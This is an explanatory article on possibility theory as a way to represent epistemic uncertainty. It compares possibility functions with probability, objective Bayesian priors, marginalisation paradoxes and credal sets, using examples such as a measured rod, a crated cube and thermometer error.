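# Possibility functions: representing uncertainty about quantities with no known distribution

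## What a possibility function is

A possibility function describes what someone knows about a quantity whose one true value is not known exactly. It gives each candidate value a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for the best-supported candidate and 0 for any that the evidence excludes. A set of candidates gets the highest number given to any of its members, whereas probability theory would add the members' numbers. Possibility theory, the branch of mathematics based on this rule, took its present form in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Since about 2017, the statistician Jeremie Houssineau and co-authors have been developing it into tools for analysing data.

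A machinist measures a steel rod with an old rule and reads 103 mm. The supplier cuts rods only to 101, 102, 103 and 104 mm. A rule that has lost a millimetre at its zero end reads a millimetre too high, and this one has worn unevenly, so the error depends on where the rod touches it. Nobody has tested the rule on rods of known length, so there is no record of how large its errors are or how often each error occurs. The machinist still knows something about the rod's length, and the problem is how to represent that knowledge.

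### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Statisticians call a quantity random when it varies from trial to trial with some regularity. A probability distribution describes such a quantity by dividing a total of 1 among the outcomes. The rule's error is plausibly random, since fifty measurements of the same rod will scatter. The rod's length stays the same through all fifty measurements, but the machinist does not know it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance of a fixed fact.

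Houssineau (2018), in *Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures*, distinguishes random quantities from fixed unknown ones using a box of dice, each biased in its own way. An operator picks whichever die they like and throws it. Houssineau models the throw as random and the pick as fixed but unknown. He concedes that one could argue the pick is random too, or that physics determines the throw. Probability suits an experiment whose outcomes would occur with stable frequencies if it were repeated endlessly. If the experiment is hard to repeat, or its outcomes show no regularity, it may be better to treat the outcome as a fixed unknown. The distinction is therefore partly a modelling choice. The machinist doesn't know how many rods of each length leave the works. If the supplier had published those figures, a probability distribution would be a fair description of this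 rod before the measurement.

Both kinds of uncertainty enter a measurement. The noise is the reading minus the length, and the noise distribution is the probability law that gives the frequency of each size of noise. Suppose tests had shown that the rule reads correctly in half of all trials and 1 mm high in 30% of them. Then a reading of 103 mm has probability 0.5 if the rod is 103 mm long and 0.3 if it is 102 mm long. These probabilities, one for each candidate length with the reading held fixed, make up the likelihood. The usual statistical methods start from the likelihood, which the machinist does not have without the tests.

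### Four candidate lengths

A possibility function f gives each candidate value x a number f(x) from 0 to 1, and the supremum (least upper bound) of these numbers is 1. With four candidates, the supremum is the largest of the four numbers. The machinist sees nothing against a length of 103, which would require no error, or 102, which would require only the millimetre of wear visible on the rule. A length of 101 would require more wear than is visible. A length of 104 would require a low reading, which wear cannot cause but a misreading could.

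| Length (mm) | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Any claim about the rod corresponds to the set A of lengths that would make it true. The possibility of the set, Π(A), is the supremum of f over A. The necessity, N(A), is 1 minus the possibility of the set of lengths outside A, and it measures how firmly the evidence supports the claim. For the claim that the rod is at most 103 mm long, the lengths in A have possibilities 0.6, 1 and 1. The largest of these is 1, so the claim has possibility 1. Only a length of 104 mm would make the claim false, and that length has possibility 0.3, so the claim has necessity 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

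| Claim | Π(A) | Possibility of the opposite | N(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 103 mm | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 102 or 103 mm | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| exactly 103 mm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| more than 102 mm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 or 104 mm | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The four possibilities add up to 2.9. Nothing goes wrong, because no step of the calculation adds them.

Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, give rules that hold in every such table. At least one of a claim and its opposite has possibility 1, and at most one has a necessity above 0. A claim with a necessity above 0 must therefore have possibility 1. The necessity of "102 or 103" can exceed that of either length alone. Here it is 0.4, while each length alone has necessity 0. The possibility that two claims are both true does not follow from their separate possibilities. For example, "at most 102" and "more than 102" both have possibility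 1, but they cannot both be true. The possibility of two claims together has to be worked out from f.

### What the numbers mean

A possibility of 1 means that there is no evidence against a value, not that the value is certain or even likely. The machinist gives both 102 mm and 103 mm a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. A possibility of 0 is a much stronger statement. *Redesigning the ensemble Kalman filter with a dedicated model of epistemic uncertainty* (Kimchaiwong, Houssineau and Johansen, 2024) points out that, like a probability of 0, it essentially means that the value is impossible, and that it takes very strong evidence to justify.

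The same paper contains an argument for giving a set the possibility of its most possible member. If nothing counts against "the rod is 103 mm long", then nothing can count against the weaker claim "103 or 104 mm", so widening a claim that has possibility 1 must leave it at 1. Addition fails this requirement, and the maximum is the simplest operation that meets it. But the argument only settles cases where one of the possibilities is 1. The rule a + b − ab also meets the requirement, yet if 101 mm and 104 mm have possibilities 0.6 and 0.3, it gives "101 or 104 mm" a possibility of 0.72, while the maximum gives 0.6. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, finds the maximum rule quite strong and complains that he has heard little argument for it.

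Refining the list of candidates gives a better defence of the maximum. Suppose the supplier turns out to cut "101 mm" rods to either 100.9 or 101.1 mm, and the evidence against each is the same as it was against 101 mm. The rival rule now raises the possibility of "about 101 mm" from 0.6 to 0.84, although the machinist has learned nothing in favour of it. Under the maximum it stays at 0.6. This fits Houssineau's reason for using the maximum, which is that a fixed unknown has a single true value, so the point of greatest possibility is the one to look for.

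Values strictly between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. Houssineau (2026), in *What should we update?*, reads f(x) as an odds ratio, the support for x divided by the support for the best candidate. If somebody had tested the rule, this ratio would be exact. For example, likelihoods of 0.3 for 102 mm and 0.5 for 103 mm would give 102 mm a ratio of 0.6. The machinist's own 0.6 for 101 mm is a judgement, and Spohn's other complaint applies to it, that possibility measures lack a clear theory of measurement because nobody has settled which magnitude they measure. The machinist can defend only the order with confidence, with 104 below 101 and 101 below the other two. Dubois and Prade describe a qualitative branch of the theory that uses only this order. A possibility can also be read as an upper bound on the probability that somebody would be willing to assign, but this reading matters mainly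 when money is at stake.

### The Gaussian case and the order of informativeness

If the supplier cut rods to any length at all, the machinist would need a function on a continuous range. The usual choice is the Gaussian possibility function,

G(m, s)(x) = exp(−(x − m)² / (2s²)),

which is the familiar bell curve rescaled so that its peak is 1. Here m is the best-supported value and s is the spread. With m = 103 and s = 1, lengths of 102 and 104 mm have possibility 0.61, and 101 and 105 mm have 0.14. The claim "between 101 and 105 mm" then has a necessity of about 0.86.

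The continuous case also shows why the definition uses a supremum. For the event "shorter than 103 mm", lengths just under 103 mm have possibilities as close to 1 as one likes, but none reaches 1. The possibilities therefore have no maximum, but their supremum, or least upper bound, is 1.

Because a possibility function does not have to total 1, it is easier to restrict to allowed values. For example, a rod cannot have a negative length, so a Gaussian probability distribution for its length must have the negative part cut off and the rest rescaled to total 1. A possibility function needs no rescaling, as long as its peak lies among the allowed values.

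Increasing s from 1 to 2 raises the possibility of every value except the peak. The possibility of 102 mm rises from 0.61 to 0.88, and that of 101 mm from 0.14 to 0.61. One function is less informative than another when it is at least as large at every value and larger somewhere, so G(103, 2) is less informative than G(103, 1). Kimchaiwong and colleagues measure how uninformative a function is by the area under its curve. For a Gaussian possibility function this area is s√(2π), which is about 2.5 mm for G(103, 1) and 5 mm for G(103, 2). The area under a probability density is always 1, so it can't be used this way. For many pairs of functions, neither is less informative than the other. For example, G(102, 1) is higher than G(103, 1) at 102 mm and lower at 103 mm.

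### One unknown, several descriptions

An apprentice takes the same reading from the same rule without looking at the rule's end. The apprentice knows that old rules can be a millimetre out but not in which direction, and so gives possibility 1 to 102, 103 and 104 mm and 0.8 to 101 mm. This function is at least as large as the machinist's at every length. Both functions describe the rod properly, but the machinist knows more. The necessity of "at most 103 mm" is 0.7 for the machinist and 0 for the apprentice, and that of "at least 102 mm" is 0.4 for the machinist and 0.2 for the apprentice.

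Kimchaiwong and colleagues state that if f describes an unknown quantity, then so does any less informative function. The constant function 1, which expresses complete ignorance, is therefore always a valid description. A function smaller than the evidence warrants is an error, because it rates some value as less possible without grounds. Dubois and Prade turn this into a cautious rule, minimal specificity, which sets every possibility as high as the known constraints allow.

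A random quantity, by contrast, has one law, so two people who propose different laws for the rule's error on the next trial cannot both be right. *Elements of asymptotic theory with outer probability measures* (Houssineau, Chada and Delande, 2019) gives the formal reason, which is that a random variable inherits its distribution from a probability measure on the underlying outcomes. For a fixed unknown, the paper replaces the random variable with an "uncertain variable", a map from possible states of the world to values. One of these states is the true one, and the states carry no probabilities, so the uncertain variable has no distribution to inherit. *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the same point, that a probability distribution characterises a random variable, whereas a possibility function only describes an uncertain one.

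If probabilities are degrees of belief, two people may also hold different distributions for the rod. But neither distribution can be a weaker version of the other in the way that the apprentice's function is a weaker version of the machinist's. If one distribution is at least as large as another at every length and both add up to 1, the two are identical.

### Origins

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle used the same structure with the scale reversed. In *Expectation in Economics* (second edition; first published 1949), Shackle (1952) treated expectation as imagining hypotheses about the future and placing each on a scale of belief, which he measured by potential surprise. A hypothesis that would cause no surprise scores 0, and a set of hypotheses is as surprising as its least surprising member. Possibility is 1 minus potential surprise, so the machinist's potential surprise would be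 0.4 for a 101 mm rod and 0.7 for a 104 mm rod.

Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, arrived at the maximum rule independently and gave the theory its name. The paper's best-known example is the number of eggs that Hans eats for breakfast. Three eggs have possibility 1, since Hans can easily eat three, and probability 0.1, since he rarely does. Eight eggs have possibility 0.2 and probability 0. Possibility here measures how easily Hans can eat that many eggs, which is a fact about Hans. Dubois and Prade distinguish this from Shackle's notion, which concerns a person's state of knowledge. The machinist's numbers are possibilities in Shackle's sense.

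Didier Dubois and Henri Prade paired possibility with necessity in a 1988 book and then developed the theory further, much of it for use in logic and artificial intelligence. Gert de Cooman's *Possibility theory I* (1997) gave it a foundation in measure and integration theory. These writers use the term "possibility distribution". *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for a class of outer measures* (2017) instead uses "possibility function", which leaves the word "distribution" for probability.

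Houssineau's 2018 paper joined the two theories. For each value x of the fixed unknown, the method multiplies the ordinary probability of an event given x by f(x). The largest product is the event's credibility. Suppose the operator with the box of dice has picked either a fair die, with possibility 1, or a die that lands on six half the time, with possibility 0.5. The products for a six are 1 × 1/6 and 0.5 × 1/2, so the credibility of a six is the larger, 0.25. If only one die is possible, the result is that die's ordinary probability of a six, so probability theory still applies to whatever is random.

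### Possibility and degrees of truth

Zadeh based possibility on fuzzy sets, which are categories with graded membership, and people have confused the two ideas ever since. In his example, an age of 28 belongs to the category "young" to degree 0.7. Even if we know that John is 28, "John is young" is only partly true. Spohn's example is Konstanz, which is on the border between a town and a city. More information about Konstanz would not settle which it is, because the words "town" and "city" are vague.

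"The rod is 101 mm long" is either true or false. Its possibility of 0.6 reflects the machinist's limited evidence, and a good caliper would replace it with 0 or 1. Possibilities also combine differently from degrees of truth. In fuzzy logic, the degree to which a rod is "long and heavy" can be calculated from the degree to which it is long and the degree to which it is heavy. Possibilities do not combine in this way, as "at most 102" and "more than 102" showed. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* attributes a long dispute in artificial intelligence, over whether one can calculate a statement's uncertainty from the uncertainty of its parts, to this confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth.

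Zadeh connected vagueness with possibility. Suppose that all anybody knows about John's age is the sentence "John is young". Zadeh takes the possibility that John is 28 to be the degree to which 28 fits the word "young". John has one exact age, and the vague sentence is the evidence about it. Spohn thinks it is a serious confusion to want to treat uncertainty as a form of vagueness, but Zadeh's step withstands this criticism if it is taken as a way to get a possibility function from a remark in ordinary language. If the supplier had told the machinist that the rod was "a shade over 100", a curve for that phrase could have supplied the four numbers in place of the worn rule.

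## Probability and possibility as descriptions of ignorance

The machinist had a reading to go on, but some people know only a range. Suppose a sealed crate, 2 m along each inside edge, holds one solid cube. The cube's side is between 0 and 2 m, and nobody knows anything more about it. The crate's owner must first choose between probability and possibility, and here the choice depends on how each one represents having no evidence.

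### The cube

The traditional tool is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probability to candidates that there is no reason to tell apart. For a cube whose side is between 0 and 2 m, spreading the probability evenly over length gives a 1/2 probability that the side is at most 1 m. But the side is at most 1 m exactly when the volume is at most 1 m³, and the volume can be up to 8 m³, so spreading the probability evenly over volume gives 1/8. Spreading it evenly over surface area, which ranges from 0 to 24 m², gives 1/4.

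The answers differ because a probability density is an amount per unit of scale. When the scale stretches, the density has to change to keep the total probability at 1. A density of 1/2 per metre of side becomes 1/(6v^(2/3)) per cubic metre at volume v, which is 1/6 at 1 m³ and 1/24 at 8 m³. An owner who is neutral about length therefore considers volumes near 1 m³ four times as probable as volumes near 8 m³, without having learned anything about volumes.

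The possibility function for the same crate is 1 at every length from 0 to 2 m. The claim "at most 1 m" and its opposite both have possibility 1, so the claim has necessity 0. Over volume, the function is 1 at every value from 0 to 8 m³, and the claim again has possibility 1 and necessity 0. Each volume has the same possibility as the length that produces it. No correction factor is needed because possibility functions are not densities, as Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) stress in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*.

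### What additivity forces

A probability distribution divides a fixed total among the candidates, so it cannot raise one without lowering another. With three or more candidates, it also cannot use a single number to mean "no evidence" for every claim that is neither certain nor impossible, whereas the constant possibility function gives every such claim the same value. Suppose the candidates are a, b and c. The claims "a", "b" and "a or b" would all need the same probability. By additivity, the third probability is the sum of the first two, so the number equals twice itself and must be 0. The probabilities of a, b and c would then add up to 0 instead of 1.

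Houssineau and colleagues call additivity the most stringent assumption in using probability for a fixed unknown, because it makes the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. With two candidates and no evidence, the best probability can do is assign 1/2 to each, but 1/2 can also describe a chance that is well supported by evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili gives each answer a probability of 1/2. The same person gives a probability of 1/2 to heads on the next toss of a coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, although only the coin's probability is based on evidence. A possibility function gives each meaning of "kichwa" a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, while probability still describes the coin. More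 generally, Dubois notes that a claim can be certainly true, certainly false or unknown, and that distinguishing these three cases takes two set functions. Their (necessity, possibility) pairs are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1) respectively.

A Bayesian, who describes every unknown by a probability distribution, can answer that one number need not do all this, because a tested coin and an untested one differ in how the probability of heads changes with new evidence. If tests have shown a coin to be fair, one more head leaves the probability at 1/2. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the probability of heads on the first toss is also 1/2, but a head raises it to 2/3 for the next. This is a good answer, but it raises a similar difficulty, since someone must now choose a probability distribution over the biases. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*,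 show how that choice can go wrong. Equal weight on every bias makes all numbers of heads in 1,000 tosses equally probable, whereas equal weight on each of the 2^1000 sequences of heads and tails puts nearly all the probability close to 500 heads. With the second weighting, even 999 heads in a row would leave the probability of heads on the last toss at 1/2.

### Four criteria for a prior that expresses ignorance

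*Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025) builds a form of Bayesian inference around possibility functions. In a 2026 lecture, Houssineau draws on that work to set four criteria for an "objective" prior, one that expresses ignorance instead of anybody's opinion. He proposes that the constant function meets all four. Its main competitor is the general rule of Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who revived objective Bayesian statistics in the 1930s. The rule sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the planned data can separate neighbouring parameter values.

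| Criterion | Even density | Jeffreys's general rule | Constant possibility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | only on a bounded range | not always | yes |
| Respects the likelihood principle | yes | no | yes |
| Invariant under change of scale | no | yes | yes |
| Coherent under partitioning | no | no | yes |

A probability prior is proper if it adds up to 1. If the cube could have any positive side, an even density would be improper, because its total would be infinite however low the density was. A possibility function only needs a supremum of 1, so the constant function 1 meets this condition on any range. The condition is easier to meet, but it does not guarantee a usable result. A Bayesian multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales, and the possibilistic version rescales so that the largest product becomes 1. In the poster for their paper, Hieu and colleagues have to assume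 that the product is bounded. One Gaussian reading with unknown mean and spread breaks that assumption, because the likelihood grows without limit as the mean approaches the reading and the spread approaches 0.

The likelihood principle requires two experiments with proportional likelihoods to lead to the same conclusions. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 12 tosses. The experimenter may have planned 12 tosses or planned to stop at the third head, but the likelihood of a bias p is proportional to p³(1 − p)⁹ either way. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, a review of objective priors, show that Jeffreys's rule gives a different prior for each plan. The posterior mean of p is 0.27 for 12 planned tosses and 0.24 for stopping at the third head. The constant function gives the same posterior for both plans, as does any prior chosen without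 regard to the design. Kass and Wasserman add that one could defend this dependence on the design, since the choice of design may itself be informative.

Jeffreys's rule handles a change of scale as well as the constant function does, giving the same answer for the cube over length and over volume. But that answer depends on which instrument the owner plans to use, even before anyone has measured the cube. If the owner plans to use a tape measure whose errors have the same size at every length, the rule gives an even density over length and a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 1 m. If the owner plans to weigh the cube on a balance with errors of constant size, the rule gives an even density over volume and a probability of 1/8.

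Coherence under partitioning means that splitting or merging candidates should not change the conclusions. Kass and Wasserman take an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer. If the candidates are "life around Sirius" and "no life around Sirius", equal probabilities give life 1/2. Splitting the second into "planets but no life" and "no planets" lowers the probability of life to 1/3. Jeffreys also used equal probabilities for finite lists, so his approach has the same problem. The constant possibility function gives every candidate possibility 1 before and after the split. Kass and Wasserman think the paradox does little harm in practice, because scientists use their judgement to choose a level of detail that suits the problem. That is fair, but this judgement is itself knowledge, so the prior no longer expresses ignorance alone.

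Only the constant possibility function can pass the last two tests for every relabelling of the candidates, because if a function gave two candidates different values, swapping their labels would change it. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, see no direct analogue of the constant function in probability theory. Proponents of objective priors have a different list of requirements. In the 2011 *Discussion of "Objective Priors"*, a defender of the best-known modern family of these priors agrees that invariance is a prerequisite, but also asks for general applicability, consistency and good behaviour after removing parameters of no interest.

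### The marginalisation paradoxes

Removing a parameter of no interest is called marginalisation. In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed that improper priors can make it go wrong. Kass and Wasserman work through one of their examples, in which a process produces n exponential waiting times. The rate is η for the first k of them and cη for the rest. The factor c is known and is not 1, but η and k are unknown. An analyst wants to know k and has no interest in η.

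The analyst puts an even, improper density on η and averages η out. Let S(k) be the sum of the first k waiting times plus c times the sum of the others. The posterior for k is then proportional to the prior for k times

c^(n−k) / S(k)^(n+1).

This posterior depends on the data only through the ratios of the waiting times to the first one. A colleague who has seen nothing but the ratios finds that their distribution depends on k and not on η. The colleague's likelihood for k is proportional to

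c^(n−k) / S(k)^n.

No prior for k will lead the colleague to the analyst's answer, even though the ratios contain everything that answer uses. The two expressions differ by a factor of 1/S(k), which depends on the data and so cannot be part of a prior.

Dawid, Stone and Zidek proved that the paradox cannot arise with proper priors. In the discussion of the 1973 paper, the Bayesian Dennis Lindley concluded from the paradox that statisticians should stop using improper priors. Objective Bayesians could not easily follow his advice, because they define complete ignorance as indifference to certain transformations, such as shifting the whole number line, and often the only priors with this property have an infinite total (Wallstrom, 2007, *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law*). The physicist Edwin Jaynes replied that the analyst and the colleague have used different prior information,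 so their answers ought to differ. Dawid, Stone and Zidek never accepted this and were still defending the paradox in the late 1990s, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*

Houssineau says that using the constant function avoids these paradoxes, and in the waiting-time example it does. The possibilistic analyst removes η by taking the largest value of η^n exp(−ηS(k)) instead of the average. The maximum is at η = n/S(k) and is proportional to 1/S(k)^n, the same power of S(k) that the colleague gets.

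This escape does not always work. Suppose two readings, 102 and 104, come from a Gaussian probability distribution with unknown mean and unknown standard deviation σ. Starting from the constant function and taking the supremum over the mean gives a function of σ proportional to σ^(−2) exp(−1/σ²), which peaks at σ² = 1. This function depends on the data only through the difference between the readings. A colleague who knows only that the difference is 2 starts from the constant function for σ and gets σ^(−1) exp(−1/σ²), which peaks at σ² = 2. To match the first answer, the colleague would need a prior proportional to 1/σ, which is unbounded if σ can be any positive number and is therefore not a possibility function.

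The proof for proper priors relies on swapping two averages, one over the discarded part of the data and one over the unwanted parameter. Houssineau's mixed method averages over the data but takes a supremum over the parameter, and these operations cannot generally be swapped. If possibility functions describe both the data and the parameter, both operations are suprema and can be swapped. So the claim holds without exception only when inference uses possibility functions throughout.

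### The Bayesian replies

Jeffreys himself gave up the idea that logic determines one correct prior for ignorance. According to Kass and Wasserman, he came to treat priors as conventions, like units of length, that an international body could settle. When the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys answered "but who needs a definition?" José Bernardo's reference priors, which the 2011 discussion defends, are instead chosen to maximise the information that the experiment is expected to add, so that the data have as much influence as possible. Kass and Wasserman report that few statisticians now claim that any prior is truly uninformative. Statisticians instead treat such priors as defaults and judge them by how well they perform. The cube is a weak objection to that position, because nobody who holds it claims that 1/2 or 1/8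 measures what the owner knows.

Another reply is that total ignorance hardly ever occurs. The owner of the crate knows that somebody made a solid cube and shipped it, that a solid cube with a 2 m side would weigh tonnes, and that people seldom pack a 1 cm cube in a 2 m crate. Bayesians of Savage's school would ask what odds the owner would accept and write down the distribution that fits them. Kass and Wasserman say that this school has no pressing need for a way of expressing ignorance. The reply works well for the cube, but it is weaker when somebody knows a good deal about most parameters of a model and next to nothing about one of them, such as the size of an instrument's errors. Houssineau's lecture lists, as an advantage of the constant function in such cases, that it can be combined with informative priors on the other parameters.

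Bayesians also argue that a prior only has to be good enough once data arrive. Suppose the owner opens the crate and measures a side of 1 m with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.05 m. An even prior over length puts the peak of the posterior at 1.00 m, and an even prior over volume puts it at 1.005 m, a difference of a tenth of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m, the peaks are at 1.00 m and 1.16 m, so the choice of prior matters more. Possibilistic priors lose their influence in the same way, as Hieu and colleagues prove, so with plenty of data the choice between probability and possibility makes little difference to the estimate.

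Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. Suppose somebody measures 100 separate quantities once each, with a standard error of 1, and wants to estimate the sum of the quantities' squares. If every quantity is really 0, the true sum is 0, but an even prior on each quantity gives a posterior mean of about 200 for the sum. Making the prior proper but very wide gives nearly the same answer. The constant possibility function does better, but its best-supported value is about 100, still far from 0. Martin (2025), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, makes the related complaint that posteriors from default priors generally give only approximately valid statements of uncertainty.

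Hüllermeier and Waegeman also describe the Bayesian argument that if somebody has to decide now, it may not matter whether the uncertainty comes from randomness or from ignorance. They answer that people can often refuse to decide, or postpone the decision and look for more information. The owner of the crate can open it, but nobody can find out in advance how a fair coin will land.

### Sets of distributions

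A person who rejects additivity can still keep probability by using a set of distributions, called a credal set. For the cube, this can be the set of all probability distributions for a side between 0 and 2 m. Some of them make a side of at most 1 m certain and others make it impossible, so its probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Describing the cube by its volume instead gives the set of all distributions from 0 to 8 m³, and the answer stays the same.

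The upper probability of a claim is the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the lower probability is the smallest. For the set of all distributions these are 1 and 0, the same as the possibility and necessity under the constant function. Other possibility functions also match sets of distributions in this way, so a possibility function compactly describes a special kind of credal set. The machinist's table for the rod corresponds to all the distributions that give 104 mm a probability of at most 0.3 and "101 or 104 mm" a probability of at most 0.6.

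Other credal sets cannot be described by a possibility function. If tests show that a bent coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, then heads and tails both have an upper probability of 0.6. No possibility function over the two outcomes can match this, because one of them must have possibility 1. Houssineau's mixed method instead puts the possibility function on the coin's bias, its probability of heads. If every bias from 0.4 to 0.6 has possibility 1, then heads and tails each have credibility 0.6.

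Data may fail to narrow the range of probabilities in a large credal set. The set of all distributions contains some that give a claim probability 0 and others that give it probability 1, and a measurement that leaves the claim open changes neither value. The claim's probability therefore still runs from 0 to 1 after the measurement. Data do narrow the range in smaller sets, but someone has to choose those sets. Kass and Wasserman describe trying to build a neighbourhood around a uniform prior on the whole number line. If the neighbourhood mixes in a small fraction of arbitrary distributions, the bounds on the estimate run from minus infinity to infinity. Finite bounds require a class so narrow that a neighbourhood of the Gaussian distribution centred at 0 contains no copy of it centred anywhere else. Wasserman proved that, under some regularity conditions, no larger class gives finite bounds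 for an improper prior.

Starting from the constant possibility function, one can learn from a measurement, because the update reweights the candidate values themselves. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif prefer possibility functions to general credal sets because credal sets can't be ordered as directly by how informative they are. But Houssineau concedes that the updated possibility function fails the usual coherence test for upper probabilities, and he proposes a separate step to repair it.

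## Writing down a possibility function from what is known

The constant function 1 suits someone with no evidence. Most people know something about the quantity, and what they know determines which function they should write down. Measurement science is a good example, because laboratories have to state how far a reading may be from the truth and often don't have a noise distribution. Suppose a technician wants to describe the error of a thermometer's next reading, in degrees Celsius. They may have limits on the error, an experienced colleague's opinion, the error's full distribution, or only its mean and standard deviation.

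### Limits and an expert's intervals

If the maker guarantees that the error never exceeds 3 °C, every error from −3 to 3 gets possibility 1 and every other error gets 0. The function is flat between the limits because the guarantee gives no reason to rank one error there above another. A technician who trusts the guarantee only to degree 0.95 gives errors outside the limits a possibility of 0.05 instead of 0, and "within 3 °C" then has a necessity of 0.95.

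An experienced colleague can usually give several intervals. Suppose she is certain that the error is within 3 °C, 90% confident that it is within 2 °C and 60% confident that it is within 1 °C. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, turn each statement into a function that is 1 inside the interval and 1 minus the confidence outside it. The technician then takes the smallest of the three values for each possible error.

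| Size of error (°C) | up to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The necessities of "within 1", "within 2" and "within 3" are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, the confidences the colleague gave. Raising any step of the staircase would lower one of them below its stated value, so this is the least informative function that is consistent with all three statements.

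The recipe loses information when the expert knows the probability of an error on each side of an interval, not just the total probability outside it. Suppose the colleague gives errors below −2 °C and errors above 2 °C a probability of 0.05 each. The interval from −2 to 2 then has confidence 0.9, so errors outside it get possibility 0.1, including those above 2 °C, although the colleague said 0.05. If the colleague adds that errors are as often negative as positive, no possibility function can record this, for the same reason that none over heads and tails could describe the bent coin. In this case, Dubois and Prade recommend attaching probabilities directly to the separate intervals. Baudrit and Dubois (2006), in *Practical representations of incomplete probabilistic knowledge*, compare this option and pairs of cumulative curves with possibility functions for an expert who knows a mean,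 a mode or a median.

Knowing the shape of the noise distribution can also tighten the possibility function. Suppose the technician knows, besides the 3 °C limits, that the distribution has a single peak at 0, so larger errors are never more frequent than smaller ones. Among such distributions, the uniform one puts the most probability far from the centre, and under it an error of size d or more has probability 1 − d/3. The technician can therefore use the triangular function f(e) = 1 − |e|/3. An error of at least 2 °C has possibility 1/3 under this function, compared with 1 under the limits alone.

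### A known distribution

If the technician knows the whole noise distribution, the obvious recipe is to divide it by its largest value so that the peak becomes 1, but this can give an event a possibility lower than its probability. Suppose long records of a digital display show that it is right with probability 0.6, one step low with probability 0.2 and one step high with probability 0.2. Dividing by 0.6 gives possibilities of 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The claim "the display is wrong" then has possibility 1/3 and probability 0.4.

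Dubois and Prade prove that, with three values, this failure occurs exactly when the largest probability p₁ is above 0.5 and the next largest is below p₁(1 − p₁), which is 0.24 here. The failure can be much worse with more values. *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data* (Baaj and Marquis, 2026) gives an example with ten classes, one with probability 0.91 and nine with probability 0.01 each. The most probable class is wrong with probability 0.09, but dividing by the largest probability gives "wrong" a possibility of only 0.011.

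A different recipe avoids the problem. If p is the density (or, for a list of values, the probability), the function

f(x) = P(p(X) ≤ p(x))

gives x the total probability of all values that are no more probable than x. For the display it gives 1, 0.4 and 0.4. To see that it bounds every event, take any event A and let x be its most probable member. Every member of A has a density of at most p(x), so A lies inside a set whose probability is f(x). The probability of A is therefore at most f(x), which is the possibility of A.

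No other function that bounds every event has a smaller area under its curve. At each level α, the level set of any such function must have probability at least 1 − α, because the values outside it have a possibility of at most α. The shortest set with a given probability consists of the values with the highest density, and those sets are the level sets of f. *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 2001) describes the function as a stack of confidence intervals around the peak, one for every level. A laboratory that reports the whole stack doesn't have to justify choosing 95%, because whoever uses the result can choose the level.

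For Gaussian noise, f(x) is the probability of an error at least as large as x − m in either direction, the two-sided tail probability that a statistician would compute as a p-value. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) calls this tail curve the "Gaussian possibility", but it is different from the Gaussian possibility function G(m, s). For a single quantity, G(m, s) is at least as high as the tail curve everywhere, so it also bounds Gaussian noise. This bound fails when G describes three or more quantities together.

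Dividing a density by its peak is still useful when the result will serve as a likelihood. It preserves the ratio between any two values, and only these ratios matter when someone multiplies the function by other evidence and rescales. Ristic, Houssineau and Arulampalam (2019), in *Target tracking in the framework of possibility theory*, propose it for converting the densities in a tracking model into possibility functions. Dividing by the peak is unsuitable when the possibility function must bound the probabilities of events.

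Both recipes depend on the scale on which the density is written. Suppose the side of the cube in the crate really were evenly distributed between 0 and 2 m. Over length the density is flat, and both recipes give every side a possibility of 1. Over volume the density grows without limit as the volume approaches 0, so it has no peak to divide by. The tightest function over volume gives a cube of side a (in metres) the possibility 1 − a/2, which is 0.5 for a 1 m cube. Both tightest functions bound the same distribution, but they rank the cubes differently. The cube's constant function, in contrast, needed no correction when the scale changed.

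Any such conversion loses information. Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke point out in *On the Connection Between Probability Boxes and Possibility Measures* that a possibility function gives every event a lower probability bound of 0, an upper bound of 1, or both. The display is right with probability exactly 0.6, but the function only bounds this probability between 0.6 and 1. Someone with a well-tested distribution and nothing to combine it with should keep the distribution.

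### Probabilities that come from bets

The numbers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 could also be the odds at which a colleague would bet on the display. As with the tested coin and "kichwa", the odds alone do not show how much the bettor knows. Dubois, Prade and Smets therefore treat betting odds as incomplete evidence about what the bettor believes.

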